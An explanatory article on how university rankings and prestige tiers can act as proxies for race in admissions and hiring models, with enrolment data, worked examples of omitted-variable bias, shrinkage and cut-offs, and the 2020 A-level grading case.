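# University prestige rankings as proxies for race in admissions and hiring models

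## How can a university's rank carry information about race?

University rankings order institutions by measures such as reputation, graduation rates, spending and research output. They are published mainly for people choosing where to study, but admissions offices and employers also use them, or some informal version of them, to judge applicants by where they studied. A doctoral programme may give weight to the college where an applicant took a first degree, and a recruiter may begin with the graduates of a few well-known universities. Software now does much of this sorting, and a university's standing is easy to include because nearly every application names the university. Racial and ethnic groups attend universities of different standing in different proportions, so data on standing also carries some information about race, weak or strong, even when race itself is not recorded.

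A selection model is a statistical or language model that scores, ranks or screens applicants for admission or a job. Its inputs, called features, include grades, test scores, years of experience and the university attended. The developer of a statistical selection model picks a target, which is the outcome the model will predict, such as a committee's past decisions or the later job performance of people already hired. A fitting procedure then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the target in past records, and the model applies those weights to new applicants.

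Race and ethnic origin are protected characteristics, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on them, and developers usually leave them out of a model's features. But other features can act as proxies, which carry information about a characteristic that is not in the data. A home postcode is a familiar proxy for race in US cities, and a first name can be another. A feature can be a proxy without anyone intending it. It can also be a useful guide to something else, such as academic preparation, and much of the disagreement about university prestige stems from this double role.

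Two measures describe how groups fare under a selection model. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who are selected. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer interviews 200 of 800 applicants from one group and 30 of 200 from another, the selection rates are 25% and 15%, and the adverse impact ratio for the second group is 0.15 / 0.25, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. A low ratio does not establish why the rates differ, and whether it is unlawful is a separate legal question.

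### Four ways a university enters a model

The simplest way to include a university's prestige in a model is to match a published ranking to each application by the university's name and add the rank as a feature. The rank can change for reasons that have little to do with any graduate, so it is less objective than it looks. UCLA Alumni's *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking* reports that the University of California, Los Angeles fell from 15th to 17th in a national table in September 2025, and suggests that a drop from 4.4 to 4.3 in a survey of other universities' administrators may have decided its place among public universities. A model that used the raw rank would have scored the same UCLA degree differently before and after the change. An exact rank also comes close to identifying a single university, so a flexible enough model can treat that university differently from those ranked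 just above or below it.

A tier list avoids some of that noise by sorting universities into a few groups, such as "top", "middle" and "other", so that the model receives only the group. Small changes in rank within a tier no longer matter, but a university just below a boundary looks very different from one just above it. Whoever makes the list chooses the boundaries, perhaps based on a ranking, acceptance rates or just recruiters' habits.

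A developer can instead let the model work out a school score from past applicants. A school score is a number that a model attaches to a university, and in this version it comes from the target itself: the average outcome of earlier applicants from that university. Because an average over a handful of people is unreliable, developers commonly pull it toward the average for everyone:

school score = (n × school average + k × overall average) / (n + k)

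Here n is the number of past applicants from the university, and k sets how strongly its score is pulled toward the overall admission rate. Suppose a programme has admitted 30% of all past applicants but only 2 of 20, or 10%, from one college. With k = 10, that college's score is (20 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30) / 30, or about 17%. The calculation uses no published ranking, but if the target is a committee's past decisions, the scores will reflect any preference the committee had for famous universities.

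Finally, a university's name can carry information about race even if the rank column is deleted. A language model, which learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, can read the name directly from a CV. That name appears in the training text alongside league tables, alumni profiles and news reports, and the associations the model has learned may affect its assessment of the applicant. For Howard University or Morehouse College, the surrounding text often includes the words "historically Black".

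### What the rankings measure

The best-known US ranking is from U.S. News & World Report, which has published one since 1983. Its newest edition, for 2027, appeared in September 2026 and covers nearly 1,700 institutions, as Williams (2026) reported in *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings*. UCLA Alumni listed the previous edition's weights for national universities that do not report admissions test scores. Student outcomes counted for 57% of the total, including 21 points for graduation rates. A survey in which presidents, provosts and deans rate the academic quality of other institutions from 1 to 5 counted for 20%. Faculty resources counted for 19%, including 8 points for spending per student and 6 for professors' salaries. Research measures counted for the remaining 4%.

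Race is not among these inputs, but several of them reflect wealth and history, as do the student bodies of the universities that score well on them. Spending and salaries depend fairly directly on endowments, tuition income and state budgets. Graduation rates depend partly on teaching and support, and partly on who enrols, because students with strong schooling and no money worries are more likely to finish anywhere. Even within UCLA, the latest six-year graduation rate was 89.3% for recipients of Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, against 94.1% for the rest. U.S. News makes some allowance for intake, which works against the advantage of wealth. It gives 10% of the weight to a college's graduation rate compared with a predicted rate, and 11% to the graduation of Pell recipients.

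Selectivity now has little direct weight in the U.S. News rankings. Test scores counted for 5% in the 2025 edition, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025), Northwestern University's student newspaper, and those five points moved to graduation rates where a college did not report enough scores. U.S. News also cut the weight on high school class standing and alumni giving in 2023. Selectivity still affects rank indirectly, since colleges that choose among many strong applicants tend to graduate most of their students and to impress the administrators who answer the survey.

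Of the ranking's inputs, that survey most reflects a university's past. In *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology*, higher education researcher Kelchen (2023) notes that college leaders have a history of giving dubious ratings or marking rivals down, and that the response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023 (44.1% among national universities). An administrator asked to rate hundreds of institutions can know only a few well and will probably rate the rest on general reputation, which took decades or centuries to form.

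Reputation surveys supply 45% of the score in the QS World University Rankings, a widely read global table, with 30% from academics and 15% from employers (QS, 2026). Citations per member of faculty supply another 20%. Universities may nominate up to 400 contacts for each survey, which favours those with large networks and the staff to cultivate them, although respondents rate institutions around the world and not only the one that nominated them. In *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*, a defence of the measure in QS's own magazine, Ross (2026) grants that reputation is partly subjective but argues that it has real effects. It does, and those effects also make reputation hard to lose. According to the QS commentary on the 2027 table, long-standing reputation somewhat shields elite universities from the declines now affecting those just beneath them.

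### Who attends which universities

Entry to selective US colleges changed after June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that colleges may not give applicants an advantage because of their race. In *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard*, Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) measured the change by linking millions of students' test records to the colleges they entered. They grouped Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students as underrepresented minorities, and defined highly selective colleges as the 65 that admitted fewer than a quarter of applicants before the pandemic. The table adds their figures for the twelve elite private "Ivy Plus" colleges to those for the other 53.

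| Students entering college | To a highly selective college, fall 2023 | Fall 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Underrepresented minorities | 3.84% | 3.14% |
| All other students | 6.19% | 6.17% |
| From lower-income neighbourhoods | 2.78% | 2.65% |
| From higher-income neighbourhoods | 7.34% | 7.09% |

In 2023 a minority entrant was 62% as likely as a non-minority entrant to go to a highly selective college, and in 2024 the figure was 51%. A highly selective college's name has therefore carried more information about race since the ruling, and the amount differs between an applicant who started college in 2022 and one who started in 2024. On these broad groupings, attendance at a highly selective college is a stronger sign of a well-off neighbourhood than of race.

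In *The Students for Fair Admissions Fallout*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen (2026) used federal enrolment data to compare more than 1,000 four-year colleges, sorted by their students' past test scores. Black students' share of Ivy League freshmen fell from 11% in fall 2023 to about 8% in fall 2024. The Hispanic share fell by a point, to 15%, while the white and Asian shares each rose by about two points, to 37% and 32%. *Race-Conscious Affirmative Action*, a 2023 study of an older cohort by the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce, found that Black students made up 13% of high school graduates but 6% of students at selective colleges. Hispanic students made up 24% of graduates and 14% of students at selective colleges.

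Later classes have mostly continued the trend. *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (Bloomberg, 2026) covered 27 elite colleges, and all but two had a smaller Black share of freshmen in fall 2025 than in fall 2023. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025), an Associated Press analysis of 20 colleges, found that the share had fallen to 2% on some campuses. *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises* (Muir, 2026) reports that the class that entered Harvard in 2026 is 9.3% Black, 11.4% Hispanic and 43.2% Asian American. The last class admitted before the affirmative action ban was 18% Black. More Black and Hispanic students enrolled in four-year universities in 2024 than in 2023, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, so these students have largely moved to lower-ranked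 universities rather than left four-year universities altogether.

All these figures are slightly uncertain because more students now decline to state their race, including 9% of Harvard's newest class. The relation between rank and race is also nonlinear. The Black share generally falls as a college's test scores rise, but VerBruggen points to earlier work showing that it used to rise again at the very top, where colleges with the most applicants could compete for Black students with high scores. That upturn has weakened since the ruling but has not vanished. Individual colleges also differ from their peers, so a college's tier is an imprecise guide to its racial makeup. Northwestern's Black share, for example, rose from about 10% to 13% in the federal data while the average for its peers fell.

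The roughly one hundred historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) were founded before 1964, mainly to educate Black Americans, but have always been open to others. In recent federal statistics, roughly three quarters of their students are Black. They enrol only about one in ten of the country's Black students, so most Black graduates do not have an HBCU on their CV. Bloem and colleagues found no evidence that Black students shifted toward HBCUs in the first year after the Supreme Court's ruling.

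In the United Kingdom there is a similar divide between the older universities and the "post-1992" universities, most of them former polytechnics that became universities under an Act of that year. Black students who go to university are less likely than white students to attend one of the older, research-intensive institutions and more likely to attend a post-1992 one, often in London or another large city. The older institutions hold most of the high places in league tables. Students of Chinese background, however, enter the most selective universities at higher rates than white students. A British university's rank is therefore a proxy for ethnicity in different directions for different groups, which a single "ethnic minority" category would hide.

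### Why the composition differs

Some of the difference results directly from exclusion. Public universities across the American South, and some private ones, refused Black students until the middle of the twentieth century. HBCUs exist largely because of that refusal. During those decades, the universities that excluded Black students built up the endowments, buildings, alumni networks and names that reputation surveys and spending measures now pick up, while HBCUs had fewer resources to do the same. In September 2023, the US secretaries of education and agriculture wrote to the governors of sixteen states that their states had underfunded historically Black land-grant universities by more than $12 billion over three decades, compared with their other land-grant universities. A ranking that rewards spending per student lowers the position of underfunded universities, regardless of how well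 they teach.

Minority students are underrepresented at highly selective colleges today mainly because a smaller share of them have high scores on the SAT admissions test, rather than because colleges exclude them. Before the 2023 ruling, minority students entered these colleges at higher rates than other students with the same score. Bloem and colleagues estimate that a minority student with a score of 1500 out of 1600 had a 25.6% chance of entering an Ivy Plus college in 2023 and an 18.8% chance in 2024, which is closer to the rate for other students. A score of 1300 marked roughly the 85th percentile of all students in the sample and the 95th percentile of minority students.

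VerBruggen and researchers at Georgetown agree on that much, though they would respond to it differently. VerBruggen attributes the pattern to gaps in academic preparation that are visible by high school. Carnevale, Schmidt and Strohl (2023), in *Race, Elite College Admissions, and the Courts*, trace those gaps further back. White pupils tend to attend low-poverty schools, while Black and Hispanic pupils tend to attend high-poverty ones. The Supreme Court has let stand both unequal school funding and segregation that no government action caused. They also report that Black children with above-average mathematics scores in kindergarten are much more likely than other children to have fallen behind by eighth grade. If this is right, a test score at 17 reflects both a student's real preparation and the school that supplied it. A college's rank depends partly on its students' preparation, so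 it also reflects the schools they came from.

Cost and family background also contribute to the link between a university's rank and race. According to Georgetown researchers, students from the top two fifths of families by socioeconomic status fill 75% of the places at selective colleges. Their study suggests that class does not fully explain the racial difference, and so that adjusting a model for income would not remove it. The study's representation ratio divides a group's share of selective-college entrants by its share of high school graduates, so that 1 means proportional representation. Among students from the wealthier half of families, the ratio was 1.56 for white students and 0.75 for Black students. Among those from the poorer half, it was 0.36 for white students and 0.29 for Black students. Class accounts for a great deal, but a racial difference remains within each half, and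 it is large in the wealthier half. Some of that difference may reflect variation in income and wealth within the wealthier half, which is a broad category.

Finally, admissions rules can widen or narrow the gap. In 2006, Michigan voters barred public universities from considering race in admissions. The Black share of undergraduates at the University of Michigan fell from about 7% that year to just under 4% in 2021, Carnevale and colleagues report, while the Black share of the state's college-aged residents rose from 16% to 19%. At colleges in the top half by test scores but outside the elite group, VerBruggen found that requiring a test was associated with roughly 13% fewer Black freshmen and 7% fewer Hispanic ones. The estimate for Black students at elite colleges was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Preferences for the children of alumni also reduce Black and Hispanic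 enrollment, since the alumni of old and wealthy colleges are disproportionately white. A change in any of these rules alters how much a college's name reveals about race within a year or two, while its rank may hardly change.

### Global rankings and nationality

When applicants come from several countries, a global ranking largely sorts them by country. According to BlueSky Thinking's *QS World University Ranking 2027*, US and UK universities make up 80% of the top ten and 42% of the top hundred in the 2027 QS table. Most people study in the country where they grew up, so a university's location is a good guide to an applicant's nationality and often to their ethnic origin. Location is a less reliable guide for American and British universities, which enrol many students from abroad, than for a university in Lagos or Dhaka.

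The rules for entering the table can also exclude universities in poor countries. QS assesses more than 8,000 institutions and ranks about 1,500. To appear, a university must be in the top fifth worldwide for academic reputation and have at least 100 papers over five years in Scopus, a database of research publications. A teaching university in a poor country may teach well and meet neither condition. A developer who uses the table as a feature then has to choose a value for unranked universities. Treating them as equal to the lowest rank is an easy default, but it groups together thousands of very different institutions.

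Governments have also based rules on university rankings. The UK's High Potential Individual visa, which opened in 2022, is for recent graduates of overseas universities that place high in global rankings. Its first list of eligible universities included none in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

### What a tier reveals about one applicant

An invented example shows how much a university's tier reveals about an applicant's race. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 are from group A and 200 are from group B. In group A, 30% attended top-tier universities, compared with 10% in group B.

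| | Top tier | All other universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Group B | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Group B's share | 7.7% | 24.3% | 20% |

Group B makes up 7.7% of the top-tier applicants (20 of 260) and 24.3% of the others (180 of 740). Even so, the tier is close to useless for guessing one person's race. The best policy is to guess A every time, with or without knowing the tier, because A is the majority both in the top tier and outside it. That guess is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. The correlation between tier and group is about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

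Across the whole pool, however, members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to have the top-tier label. Any weight a model puts on the label will therefore affect the two groups unequally, even though the model cannot identify each person's group. A developer can truthfully report that a feature barely predicts race even when that feature separates the groups on average.

National figures show the same pattern as the invented pool, but with a smaller contrast. About a third of the college entrants studied by Bloem and colleagues were from underrepresented minorities. Combined with the entry rates for 2024, this implies that these students were around 20% of entrants to highly selective colleges and 34% of entrants to all other colleges. As in the invented pool, the majority group is the better guess for a student at either type of college.

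An HBCU's name, unlike a tier, can be strong evidence of an individual applicant's race. Let group B be the Black applicants in the pool, and suppose that 12 of the 1,000 applicants hold degrees from one HBCU where three quarters of the students are Black. If those 12 reflect the college's racial makeup, 9 of them are Black. An applicant with that name on a CV then has a 75% chance of being Black, compared with 20% for an applicant picked at random, so the best guess changes from A to B. But the name identifies only 9 of the 200 Black applicants, and its absence reveals almost nothing about the other 191. A developer who replaces every name with a tier removes most of what the model could infer about those 12 people individually, but leaves the gap of 30% against 10% unchanged.

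## How does a model turn a difference in rank into unequal outcomes?

The simplest selection models add up points. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, and the sum is the applicant's score. Statisticians call such a score linear. For any linear score, the gap between two groups' averages splits exactly into one part per feature:

gap in average score = sum over features of (weight × difference between the groups' averages on that feature)

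Suppose an employer's model gives 5 points per grade point, 10 points for a degree from a top-tier university and 2 points per year of experience.

| Feature | Weight | Group A average | Group B average | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | +0.5 |
| Top-tier university | 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | +2.0 |
| Years of experience | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.5 |

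A feature affects the gap between the groups' scores only if the model gives it weight and the groups differ on it. University rank alone would produce a larger gap than the actual one, because group B's longer experience offsets part of its effect. Grades affect the scores but barely affect the gap, since the groups' grades are almost equal.

In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 30% of group A and 10% of group B attended top-tier universities. Suppose a model that uses only the tier selects 50% of top-tier applicants and 10% of the others. It selects 176 of the 800 people in group A (120 + 56) and 28 of the 200 in group B (10 + 18). The selection rates are 22% and 14%, a gap of 8 points, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.64. A top-tier degree raises the chance of selection by 40 points, and people in group A are 20 points more likely to have one, so the formula gives the same gap (0.40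 × 0.20 = 0.08).

The gap shrinks if the model gives a top-tier degree a smaller advantage. Suppose later job performance would justify an advantage of only 16 percentage points. With the same 204 places, the model would select about 32.2% of top-tier applicants and 16.2% of the others. The selection rate would be 21.0% for group A and 17.8% for group B, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and a ratio of about 0.85. About eight places would move from group A to group B.

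### Where the weight comes from

A weight of 40 points can have three sources. Graduates of top-tier universities may perform better. Race may be correlated with the target, so that a model with no race column attributes part of that correlation to the university. Or the target may reflect a past preference for famous universities. An auditor can't distinguish these sources from the weight alone and needs further tests.

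The most straightforward source of a university's weight is its graduates' real performance. A selective university admits people with strong records and may also teach them well or give them useful contacts. If its graduates do better work than others with similar grades, a model fitted to job performance will give the university a positive weight. The accurate weight in the pool is 16 points, which still leaves the gap of 3.2 points.

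### Leaving race out of the data

Deleting race from the data can change the weights on the features that remain. Let Y be the target, let T be 1 for a top-tier university and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Suppose that past records follow this pattern:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂R + error

Here b₁ is the difference that tier makes among people of the same group, and b₂ is the difference between the groups among people of the same tier. Tier also carries some information about group:

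R = a₀ + aT + remainder

A model with no R column has only T to work with. Substituting the expression for R into the equation for Y gives

Y = (b₀ + b₂a₀) + (b₁ + b₂a)T + combined error

The fitted weight on tier is therefore b₁ + b₂a, whereas it would be b₁ if the model included race. Economists call the extra term, b₂a, omitted-variable bias. It disappears if the groups have the same outcomes within each tier (b₂ = 0) or if tier carries no information about group (a = 0). The fitting procedure adds the term because it improves predictions from the remaining features.

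Yang and Dobbie (2020) derive the same formula in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* and illustrate it with 100 invented defendants, half Black and half white. The model predicts who will miss a court date. Eight in ten of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with three in ten of the white defendants. With race in the regression, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points.

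| How the model treats race | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race directly | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Omits race | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Removes race's effect from the other weight | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

Omitting race removes much of the gap, but the remaining gap is 8 points larger than the defendants' records alone would produce. The last row uses the gap formula again. The groups differ by 50 points in how often they have a record, and 0.541 × 0.50 is about 0.27.

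Yang and Dobbie get that last row by including race when they estimate the weights, then neutralising it when they make predictions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, had also proposed a way to remove proxy effects while losing less accuracy than banning the correlated features would. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, argues that a developer needs the protected characteristic during training to measure how much of an inequality other features justify, but that the final model should not use it. The lawyers she consulted strongly preferred to delete it from the start.

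The size of the bias depends on how strongly the feature predicts race. In the pool, group B makes up 7.7% of top-tier applicants and 24.3% of the others, so a is about −0.17. If past outcomes were 10 points lower for group B within each tier, b₂ would be −0.10 and the bias would add only 1.7 points to the weight on a top-tier degree. Even a difference of 100 points would add less than 17, so omitting race cannot by itself turn a justified weight of 16 into a weight of 40.

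The effect is larger for the name of an HBCU. In the version of the pool where group B is Black, 9 of the 12 graduates of one HBCU are Black, as are 191 of the other 988 applicants. The difference between those shares, a, is 0.75 − 0.19, or 0.56. The same 10-point difference in outcomes would therefore produce a 5.6-point penalty for all 12 graduates, including the three who are not Black.

### A target that records past favouritism

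A model fitted to a committee's past decisions predicts what the committee would decide, which may not reflect how well an applicant would perform. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used such a program in the 1980s. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) recounts that an employee watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until it matched them. To match them, the program had to give negative weights to women and to applicants it classed as "non-Caucasian". The UK's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors".

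*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats that program as a standard example of biased training data. An employee tuned it by hand, but a fitting procedure does the same thing automatically. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built a tool that rated CVs for technical jobs from one to five and trained it on ten years of its own hiring, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The University of Texas's GRADE system for doctoral admissions also learned from a committee's decisions.

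The medical school's program used ethnicity explicitly. If a developer deleted that column and refitted the model, some of the selectors' bias would shift to correlated features, according to the omitted-variable formula, possibly including an applicant's previous school or university. But a committee can produce a racial gap without considering race if its members favour famous universities, perhaps because they attended them. If they gave top-tier applicants a 40-point advantage where performance justified 16, the model will learn the 40-point advantage, and the surplus 24 points will add 4.8 points to the gap between the groups. Adding race to the regression would not remove this surplus, because the committee favoured top-tier applicants from both groups.

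All three sources can contribute to one weight. Suppose performance justifies 16 of the 40 points, the committee's decisions were also 10 points less favourable to group B within each tier, and the rest comes from a preference for famous names.

| Source | Points of weight on a top-tier degree | Points of gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real performance | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| Omitted race | 1.7 | 0.3 |
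| Past favouritism toward famous universities | 22.3 | 4.5 |
| Total | 40.0 | 8.0 |

A developer would see only the total of 40. Checking the model against more of the committee's decisions would not help, because the model would predict them well.

The usual advice that more features make better predictions may not hold when the label is flawed. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares models fitted to an imperfect label with and without a particular feature. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, including the feature generally helps. But omitting it generally gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions.

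University prestige is probably positively correlated with both committee decisions and performance, so whether dropping it improves the model depends on how much the committee overvalued it. In the pool, the fitted weight on university tier is 40 points, which is 24 too high. Dropping the tier would make the weight 16 points too low, a smaller error, so the model would predict performance more accurately, provided that the committee's decisions were right on average across the pool. With a single feature, this holds whenever the fitted weight is more than twice the justified one. A weight of 16 would be more accurate than either, but finding it requires data on performance.

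### Pulling an applicant toward the school's average

The 16-point advantage is an average, and the right allowance for a particular applicant depends on what other evidence the model has. Suppose every applicant takes a test that measures ability with some error. If abilities and errors follow bell curves, the best estimate of an applicant's ability is a compromise between the person's own score and the average for the person's school:

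estimate = λ × own score + (1 − λ) × school average

λ = variance of ability within the school / (variance of ability within the school + variance of test error)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. The school-score formula pulled a college's average toward the average for everyone, and this one pulls an applicant's estimate toward the average for their college. λ ranges from 0, when the test is useless and every applicant from the same school gets the same estimate, to 1, when the test is perfect and the school has no effect on the estimate.

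If the variance of ability is 150 and the variance of test error is 100, λ is 0.6. Two applicants both score 80, one from a school that averages 75 and the other from a school that averages 55. Their ability estimates are 78 and 70, respectively. The applicant from the lower-scoring school would need to score about 93 to get an estimate of 78.

On these assumptions, the lower estimate is accurate, because applicants who score 80 at the lower-scoring school have an average ability of 70. Good luck explains more of the high scores there. A student at that school whose true ability is 80 would average 80 over many sittings of the test, but the model's estimates would average 70. For an equally able student at the other school, the estimates would average 78. The model's estimates are therefore accurate for people with the same score but unequal for people with the same ability. Defenders of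 prestige tend to compare people with equal scores, while critics tend to compare people with equal ability.

Better evidence about each applicant reduces the conflict. If each applicant took a second, equally reliable test and the model averaged the two, the error variance would fall to 50 and λ would rise to 0.75. The difference between the model's estimates for the two applicants who score 80 would shrink from 8 points to 5. A university's standing is therefore most useful to a model when it has little other information, such as when a recruiter's software reads only a short CV.

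Economists first used this reasoning to explain racial differences in pay. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model, an employer sees an imperfect signal of a worker's productivity and pays what it expects the worker to produce. If the employer also knows the worker's race, it can adjust its estimate toward the average for that racial group, just as the formula above adjusts an estimate toward the school's average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, as opposed to discrimination from dislike.

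Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that Phelps's model "does not constitute economic discrimination, statistical or otherwise". *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) explains that they reserved the term for differences in average pay between groups with the same range of productivity. If pay equals expected productivity, a less reliable signal makes the employer misjudge individuals, but the errors cancel out and the groups earn the same on average. Average pay differs when pay does not rise in a straight line with estimated productivity, for example because the employer dislikes risk.

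Selection follows a step instead of that straight line, because an applicant either gets the place or does not. Take two groups whose abilities both average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The signal's reliability, λ, is 0.8 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, perhaps because recruiters know how to read transcripts from the first group's universities. The less reliable signal keeps more of the second group's estimates close to 60. If the employer takes everyone with an estimate above 70, it selects about 13% of the first group and 6% of the second. If it takes everyone above 50, it selects about 87% of the first group and 94% of the second. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) shows in general terms that this kind of discrimination comes from differences in how much a population's observable traits reveal about skill.

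Hiding group membership from the decision-maker does not prevent unequal outcomes. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) models scores that are already the best estimates of ability, so knowing an applicant's group adds no useful information. If the scores are equally informative for two groups but one group's average is lower, its qualified members are still less likely to be selected than those of the other group.

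### England's A-level grades in 2020

A-levels are the exams that most university applicants in England take at 18. The government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades without them. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and a ranking of the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how a statistical model turned this information into grades.

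For each school and subject, Ofqual's 2020 model began with the share of students who had received each grade over the previous three years. It adjusted those shares if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past students had received the top grade, A*, and the adjustment raised this to 7.9%. With 35 students in 2020, the top three received an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B, while the lowest-ranked student failed. A later step could move students near a grade boundary to correct the national distribution of grades.

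For most students, the teacher's estimate of the grade had no effect. The student's work determined their place in the rank order, and the school's record largely determined which grades were available. This gave the school's record more weight than the formula with λ would, because an exceptional student could not raise the top grade available.

Ofqual had a reason to distrust the teachers' grades. It found that accepting all of them would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, partly because teachers usually predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others. In a test on 2019 data that excluded very small classes, the model's grades were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, but the test relied on the assumption that the rank orders were correct.

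Ofqual treated small classes differently because the results of a few past students are a poor guide to the next students' results. It considered combining the model's prediction with the teachers' grades according to the number of students, using a formula of the same form as the school-score formula, with k = 6. But this would have given the teachers' grades noticeable influence even in fairly large classes, and switching the formula off at a fixed class size would have treated similar schools very differently. Ofqual chose a gradual transition instead. Students in the smallest classes received their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous.

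Ofqual found that 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and it found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against demographic or socio-economic groups. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), which compares teachers' grades with calculated ones, found similar adjustments across social groups overall. The changes at A and A* were larger for better-off students, while those at lower grades were larger for less well-off students.

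Many students and parents were angry anyway, especially about very able students at schools with average results. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, a later Ofqual report, describes attempts to find such students before results day. One method flagged 0.4% of entries and another 0.3%, but Ofqual could not tell which of those students the model had graded wrongly, because nobody knew what they would have scored. Ofqual apologised, and on 17 August, four days after results day, it announced that everyone would get the higher of the two grades (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

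*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), named after the students' protest chant, argues that adjusting teachers' grades for a school's past accuracy is reasonable if the school's staff and grading habits are stable. The unfairness came from tying individual grades so closely to the school's past pattern, when a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement. The case concerned schools and social class more than universities and race, but it shows that comparing group averages can miss serious errors about individuals.

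### When grades and prestige interact

In a linear score, a top-tier degree adds the same number of points for everyone. More flexible models, such as decision trees and neural networks, can let its value depend on other features. Statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose that half the applicants in every part of the pool have high grades and that a flexible model selects them at these rates:

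| | Top tier | All other universities |
|---|---|---|
| High grades | 70% | 18% |
| Ordinary grades | 30% | 2% |

Selection rates still average 50% for the top tier and 10% for the rest, so the overall gap between the groups remains 8 points. But high grades now raise the chance of selection by 40 points at a top-tier university and by 16 points elsewhere. Although the two groups have identical grades, high grades raise the selection rate by 18.4 points in group B and 23.2 points in group A, because group B has fewer top-tier graduates. The gap between the groups is therefore 10.4 points among applicants with high grades and 5.6 points among those with ordinary grades.

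A model might learn to give high grades more weight when they come from a prestigious university. There may be a good reason for this, since a high grade may be a more reliable sign of ability at a university with demanding courses. The model might also learn the pattern from the decisions of a committee that read transcripts from famous universities more carefully. Prestige can also have the opposite interaction with grades, helping mainly applicants whose grades are weak.

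Interactions also let a model combine weak proxies. A mid-ranked university, a home postcode and membership of a particular student society may each reveal little about race but a good deal together. The omitted-variable formula above covers only additive models. Yang and Dobbie consider additivity a fair simplification for criminal risk tools, most of which add up points, but it is less suitable for a language model that reads a whole CV.

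### Strict cut-offs

Some recruiters consider applicants from less prestigious universities only after they run out of applicants from the top tier. How unequal the outcomes are then depends on the number of places. The results below are for the pool of 1,000, with applicants chosen at random within each tier.

| Places | Group A selection rate | Group B selection rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
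| 204 | 23.5% | 7.8% | 0.33 |
| 260 | 30% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 630 | 65% | 55% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

With 204 places, the filter produces a ratio of 0.33, about half the 0.64 that resulted from selecting 50% of the top tier and 10% of the rest. The ratio improves only when the employer starts taking people from other universities, although the order of applicants never changes. Žliobaitė makes the same point with an extreme case, in which a model ranks every candidate of one nationality above every candidate of another. If the employer interviews everyone, the decisions show no disparity. But the ranking is still as biased as it could be, and a disparity will appear if the next round has fewer places.

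A cut-off can also magnify a modest gap in scores. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.3 standard deviations apart, a cut-off at the higher group's average selects 50% of that group and 38% of the other, a ratio of 0.76. Raising the cut-off by two standard deviations reduces those rates to 2.3% and 1.1%, a ratio of 0.47. The gap formula still gives the exact difference in average scores, but it does not give the difference in selection rates. The most selective employers and degree programmes can therefore have the lowest ratios even if they use the same scores as everyone else.

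### When decisions become training data

A model's decisions often become training data for its next version. The college in the earlier example, with 2 of 20 past applicants admitted, had a school score of about 17%. If the programme starts to reject everyone from colleges with scores below 20%, this college's score will fall as more of its graduates apply, even though the programme learns nothing new about them. After 20 more applicants, the college's record is 2 admissions out of 40, and its score is 10% if k and the overall rate stay the same. After another 20, its score is 7%.

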